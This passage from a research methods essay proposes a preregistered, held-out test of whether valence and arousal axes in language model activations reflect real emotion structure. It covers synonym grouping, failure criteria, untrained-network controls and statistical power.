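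The team should hold out whole groups of synonyms, because a random split can put one synonym in the training set and another in the test set. In Gemma, "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987. If "scared" is used to fit an axis, the axis will almost certainly place "afraid" correctly, and the test will measure little more than whether the model treats two synonyms alike. The team should form the groups from a thesaurus or from people's judgements, because if it used the model's own cosines, which emotions count as new would depend on the geometry being tested.

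Extra synonyms add very little to the sample size. If the scores of k synonyms correlate at ρ, they are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent emotions, so two synonyms with ρ = 0.95 are worth 1.03. Two words per group are still useful as two wordings of one emotion. The team averages each pair into a single data point, which leaves 80.

Two language models from different developers write the stories. For each word, each writer produces two stories on each of 100 shared topics, one for each of two differently phrased instructions, without using the word or its synonyms. That gives 400 stories per word. The team finds its axes using the first writer's stories on topics 1 to 50 and tests them on the second writer's stories on topics 51 to 100. The other two combinations of writer and topics help explain a failure. If an axis works on the first writer's stories about new topics but not on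 the second writer's stories, the change of writer caused the failure. Hollowell proposes a similar check, using a second generator or human-written vignettes.

These are far fewer stories per emotion than the 1,200 in the Claude study, but the number of emotions limits precision more. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, extended his replication to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. When he resampled the 1,200 stories per emotion, the correlation between PC2 and human arousal ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.009 to 0.023. With 200 stories per group in each half of the test, that standard deviation would grow to between 0.02 and 0.06. Having only 80 emotions adds an error of about 0.06 to the estimate of a correlation of 0.66.

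### Decisions to make in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. *Reproducibility*, a 2025 paper on AI governance, reports that AI research venues did not require it and recommends that they do. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) offers a template for behavioural experiments. Most of it also suits studies of activations. Researchers using it specify the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, rules for excluding data, a decision rule for each hypothesis, and a history of the pilot tests. To show why this matters, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

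Researchers who can choose a layer after seeing the results have similar freedom in what they report about emotion geometry. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between PC2 and arousal is 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. Hollowell had registered layer 17 as two-thirds of the way through the model, with layer 18 as a check. From the smallest base model to the largest, the correlation appears to rise by 0.168 at layer 17 but by 0.012 at layer 18.

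Scoring rules can create the same problem. In his first study, Hollowell tried to match 12 emotional scenarios to the vectors for their emotions. None matched under the strict rule. After he subtracted each vector's average activity and counted any match in the top 15, all 12 matched. He introduced that rule after the failure, so he reported the second result only as a clue for later work.

The test should therefore fix these choices:

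- **Layers:** the average result over all layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the model. The team also repeats the analysis with each layer left out, because two of Hollowell's registered results turned out to depend on a single layer. Khan and colleagues used another defensible method, choosing the layer by how well it distinguished emotions in separate data and keeping it for all the sentiment tests.
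- **Preprocessing:** tokens from the 50th onward, minus the mean over the training emotions, with the directions that dominate neutral text removed. The results without this removal appear alongside but don't decide any hypothesis.
- **Signs:** training emotions named in advance determine which end of each axis is positive.
- **Ratings:** NRC-VAD, with no switch to other norms after seeing the results.

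A registration is convincing only if outsiders can check when it was made. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts*, a preregistered study from 2026, acknowledges that its registration is dated only in a private repository, with no independent timestamp. A public registry provides one. The team can also lock the test data, as *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) did. Its code gave access to a sealed test set only if the registration was on file and unaltered, and a fixed script opened each set once.

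Critics object that a team could explore freely and then register whichever analysis worked. Vaccaro would require teams to report their history of pilot tests, but this still relies on honesty. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stronger safeguard: registering the study before the test model exists, along with a rule for which new release qualifies. The team could develop its methods on Gemma 2 and commit to testing them on the next qualifying open-weight models from three other developers.

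Hollowell's six-model study is the closest existing example of a preregistered test of emotion geometry. He locked his predictions and minimum effect sizes on 20 July 2026, before extracting vectors from five of the six models. Some predictions were wrong. He expected PC1's share of the variance to rise with model size, but it fell by almost five percentage points. He also expected instruction tuning to strengthen the match with arousal, but the match weakened at every size, though by less than his minimum effect size. He discloses that he chose which results to group for statistical correction after seeing each model's values, five days after locking the plan.

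### Statistics and criteria for failure

The team divides the 80 groups into five sets of 16. It finds the axes using four sets, applies them to the fifth, and repeats this until each set has been held out once. The thresholds in the table are judgement calls, so they are useful only if the team publishes them before the test.

| Hypothesis | Statistic | Null or rival | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
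| 1. Emotions differ beyond noise | Agreement between emotion vectors from the two sets of texts | Emotion labels shuffled among stories on the same topic | The agreement doesn't exceed 99% of the shuffles |
| 2. A low-dimensional subspace recurs | Share of held-out emotions' repeatable variance, in new texts, that three directions from the old texts capture | The same shuffles | The share is below one third, or below 80% of what three directions found in the new texts capture |
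| 3. A frozen axis predicts ratings | Correlation between held-out emotions' positions and human ratings, for valence and arousal separately | Ratings shuffled among groups; static embeddings | The 95% interval extends to 0.4 or below, or the axis doesn't clearly beat static embeddings |
| 4. Two dimensions beat rivals | Share of held-out emotions' variance that human ratings predict | Other second dimensions; richer models | Another second dimension does as well as arousal (weak version), or a richer model does clearly better (strong version) |
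| 5. The structure is special to emotion | Difference in correlation between emotions and other word sets | No difference | The 95% interval for the difference includes zero |

*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) also uses a minimum effect size instead of a p-value threshold to decide whether to pass or shelve an idea. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) adds a third verdict, "unscoreable", for cases where a measurement fails its validity check. The team could use that verdict if, for example, readers can't tell which emotion one writer's stories depict.

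**Recurrence in new texts.** For hypothesis 2, let W hold the three directions found in the old texts. For each held-out emotion i, let bᵢ and b′ᵢ be its centred averages over two halves of the new texts. The share is

Σᵢ (Wᵀbᵢ) · (Wᵀb′ᵢ) / Σᵢ bᵢ · b′ᵢ.

The test counts only variance that repeats in both halves, as in cross-validated PCA. It uses three directions instead of two because PC2 and PC3 in Gemma are so close in variance that they can rotate into each other.

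Passing the test of hypothesis 2 would be a weak result on its own, because word choice is enough to make the arrangement recur. Hollowell used most of the emotions to fit a rotation from one Gemma model's vectors to another's, then checked whether the rotation put a left-out emotion closer to its own vector in the second model than to any of the other 170. When the two models' vectors came from stories on different topics, this worked for 87% to 92% of emotions. A simple comparison of the words in the stories, with no model or rotation, matched 88% correctly.

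**Frozen axes.** The valence axis in hypothesis 3 is PC1 of the training emotions. PC2 would be a poor choice for arousal, because arousal fell to the third component in all six models when Hollowell fitted the PCA to only the 45 emotions rated in 1977. The team should instead use ridge regression, with a fixed penalty, to combine the first five components into an axis that matches the training emotions' arousal ratings. Hollowell similarly recommends that future work use held-out emotions and a band of layers to measure how much arousal a small subspace, specified in advance, contains.

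Testing on new emotions removes the main objection to fitted axes, because overfitting then lowers the correlation instead of inflating it. Hollowell used a regression on several components and got a correlation of 0.89 for arousal in Gemma, close to the 0.87 that *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reports for Llama, but both figures come from the same emotions used for fitting.

An even stricter test would carry the axis from one model to another. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* shows that this is possible. The researchers learned a translation between two models' activations from ordinary photographs, without using the emotion vectors or their labels. The translated emotion vectors had an average cosine of 0.47 with the second model's own vectors, up from almost zero before translation. With photographs of neutral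 faces, the average was 0.70. A team working with text could learn the translation from encyclopedia articles and then test whether the first model's arousal axis orders emotions in the second.

**Rival dimensions.** Hypothesis 4 reverses the direction of prediction, going from human ratings to a model's vectors. The team uses the training emotions to estimate how the vector changes with each rating. It then predicts the whole vector of a held-out emotion from that emotion's ratings and measures how much of the variance the prediction explains. The team compares valence plus arousal with valence alone, valence plus dominance, and valence plus intensity, meaning the distance from neutral valence. It includes intensity because PCA's arch effect could produce an axis that tracks it.

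The weak version of the hypothesis is that arousal is the best second dimension, and the strong version is that little remains after it. The team could reject the strong version if adding dominance improves the prediction by more than half as much as adding arousal did, or if sorting the emotions into ten families works better than valence and arousal together. Drawing emotions equally from the four quarters of the valence-arousal plane favors arousal over dominance, so the team should repeat this comparison on groups drawn without regard to ratings. The test can't distinguish Russell's axes from Watson and Tellegen's rotated ones. A claim about circular order would need its own test, with the order stated in advance.

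The strong version will probably fail. Hollowell removed the plane of PC1 and PC2 from the smallest and largest base models, and the rotation still placed 96.5% of left-out emotions nearest their own vectors. When he kept only the first two components of the smaller model's vectors, the correct emotion typically ranked 17th out of 171, so the plane locates an emotion only roughly. With ten components, the correct emotion typically ranked first, though 26% of emotions were still mismatched.

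**Non-emotional words.** For hypothesis 5, the two models write stories on the same 100 topics about 80 occupations, 80 kinds of place and 80 kinds of food. NRC-VAD rates ordinary words too, so the team then repeats the whole analysis to see whether the axes are part of meaning in general. The team should also apply the axes found among emotions directly to the control words. If that works, the two sets of words share the directions themselves, not only the type of structure.

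The control lists must vary in valence and arousal as much as the emotions do. Otherwise, a list of mostly neutral foods would make emotions look special just because the food ratings vary less. If the true correlation between an axis and valence ratings is 0.7, halving the spread of the ratings reduces it to 0.44.

### Static embeddings and untrained weights

The first control repeats Hollowell's comparison with averaged static embeddings. His result for Gemma 2 27B holds in the other five models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 for valence and 0.13 to 0.18 for arousal across all six. But the valence correlations depend heavily on preprocessing. In the four smaller models, they are only 0.03 to 0.07 when the neutral directions are not removed. For a fair comparison, an arousal axis should be fitted to the embeddings too.

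A second control replaces the trained weights with random ones. A random network can still preserve a good deal of emotion geometry because it assigns each token its own list of numbers, so two emotions whose stories share many words will have similar averages. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which searches for interpretable features in individual coordinates, reports scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for untrained copies of three models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions, where 0.5 is chance. It attributes the untrained copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection.

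In other studies, training made even less difference. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used linear probes to read chemical properties from a network that designs molecules. For drug-likeness, the trained network scored 0.586 and an untrained copy scored 0.581. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so the probes hadn't detected what training accomplished. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem with automated scores for how well people or models can explain a network's features.

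The team should test two kinds of untrained network. The first has random weights throughout, so its geometry can come only from which tokens the stories use. The second keeps the trained embeddings but has random layers, which shows whether random mixing of the embeddings would improve the axes. If the trained layers do no better than these random layers, the test has not detected any organisation of the emotions by the trained layers.

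These controls take little compute, since none of them requires training a model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test against random copies is valid with any number of copies, but with B copies the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. The paper also suggests testing partly trained checkpoints, which would show whether the axes appear early in training, when the model learns word statistics, or later.

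### How many emotions are enough

The power of a test is the chance that it detects an effect that really exists. With Fisher's conversion of a correlation r to z, the number of emotions needed for 90% power at the 5% level is

n = ((1.96 + 1.28) / (z₁ − z₀))² + 3,

where z₁ comes from the true correlation and z₀ from the value the team wants to rule out. For r = 0.5 against zero, z₁ is 0.549 and z₀ is 0, so n is 38.

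| True correlation | Value to rule out | Held-out emotions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 113 |
| 0.72 (valence in Gemma) | 0.4 | 48 |
| 0.66 (arousal in Claude) | 0.4 | 80 |

The test has to show more than a nonzero correlation, because even a poor arousal axis would correlate slightly with arousal ratings. The sample size therefore comes from the fifth row. With 80 emotions, the observed correlation has to reach 0.57 for the interval to stay above 0.4. An axis with a true correlation of 0.5 would pass about 20% of the time. With the 45 rated emotions in the Claude and Gemma studies, the power to distinguish a correlation of 0.66 from 0.4 is only 67%.

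The calculation assumes that the 80 groups are independent, which is another reason to count groups of synonyms instead of words. It also treats the five sets of held-out predictions as if they came from one axis, so the final p-value should come from the shuffled ratings rather than the formula.

Telling apart the valence correlations for the layers and static embeddings (0.72 and 0.48) would take 145 emotions in each sample if the samples were separate. Both correlations use the same emotions, so much of the error cancels. When Hollowell compared Gemma models of different sizes, allowing for this reduced the error to about a quarter of its original size. The reduction will be smaller here because embeddings and later layers are less alike than two Gemma models, but 80 emotions would suffice if the error fell by about a quarter. For arousal, where the correlations are 0.67 and 0.18, 57 emotions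 would suffice even with separate samples.

The test of Hypothesis 5 has the least power, because the emotions and the control words are separate samples. With 80 emotions and 240 control words, it has 90% power to distinguish 0.70 from 0.41, but less power for closer values. Finding no difference would therefore be weak evidence that none exists, and the registration should include this caveat. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* set a precedent by calculating power in advance and accepting that it would be low for one of the verdicts.

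The team should require each result to appear in all three models. That makes a false positive less likely, so the team doesn't need to correct for testing several models, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss. If each model has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all three pass is between 73% and 90%, depending on how closely their errors are related.

### Turning seven tones into a test

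Usman's study of seven message tones could test hypothesis 1 with almost no changes, by shuffling the tone labels among the conversations on each task. It could not test hypothesis 3, because with seven conditions the true correlation would have to be 0.92 to have a 90% chance of reaching significance. Grouping the tones in advance wouldn't help enough. If Usman had predicted that both of his pleasant tones would score above all three of his unpleasant ones, the prediction would have come true by chance one time in ten. With four tones of each kind, that would fall to one time in 70.

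A real test of a valence axis for tones would need about 40 tones, each with 20 differently worded messages, half permitting shortcuts and half forbidding them. People who haven't seen the results would rate every message for valence and arousal, since published norms cover words but not whole messages. Using each message once on each of four tasks would take 3,200 conversations, 20 times as many as Usman ran but still manageable for a 0.8-billion-parameter model. He would also need to subtract the mean over all the tones instead of the calm average, choose the layers in advance, and fit the axis to some tones and tasks before testing it on others.

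An easier test would keep the number of tones small. The researcher could extract a valence axis from stories about other emotions in the same model, freeze it, and measure where eight new tones fall on it. The tones would then have no influence on the axis. A success would link the tones to valence, but it would not show that valence is the main way they differ.

### What each reading predicts

| Hypothesis | The axes organise the emotions | The axes are artifacts of small samples and labelling | The axes belong to language and the texts |
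|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emotions differ beyond noise | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
| 2. A subspace recurs in new texts | Yes, with both writers | No | Yes, and in static embeddings too, though it may change with the writer |
| 3. A frozen axis predicts unseen emotions | Yes, clearly better than static embeddings | No, correlations near zero | Yes; static embeddings do about as well if vocabulary is enough |
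| 4. Two dimensions beat rivals | Yes, including the strong version | No consistent winner | Possibly, with the same winner in static embeddings |
| 5. The structure is special to emotion | Yes | No | No, other words show similar axes |

Hypotheses 1 to 3 separate the second reading from the other two. If a frozen axis predicts the ratings of unseen emotions in another writer's stories, sampling error and free labelling cannot explain the result. The comparison with static embeddings and hypothesis 5 separate the first reading from the third, but less cleanly. If the layers clearly beat the embeddings and the control words show the same axes, the model would have learned more than vocabulary, but about meaning in general rather than emotion in particular. That would favour the conceptual version of the language reading over the lexical one.

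Valence might also pass hypothesis 3 while arousal fails because it depends on the writer, as it did for van der Ben and colleagues. Testing the five hypotheses would not show whether a model uses the axes. To find out, the team would have to steer the same models along the frozen axes and compare the effects with those of steering along random directions that disturb the activations equally.

### A checklist for published claims

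- How many conditions are there, after counting synonyms as one? Fewer than about 40 can't reliably detect a correlation of 0.5.
- Does each condition have many wordings, or many runs of one?
- Did the researchers choose the layer, the component and the labels before seeing the results, and can an outsider verify the date?
- Do the ratings come from people, and did the researchers test the axis on emotions they hadn't used to find it?
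- Did they hold out whole groups of synonyms?
- Does the axis work on texts by another writer about other topics?
- How well do static embeddings and an untrained network do on the same texts?
- Did anyone run the analysis on words that have nothing to do with emotion?
- For a claim about two dimensions, which rivals did the researchers test, and how much variance was left over?
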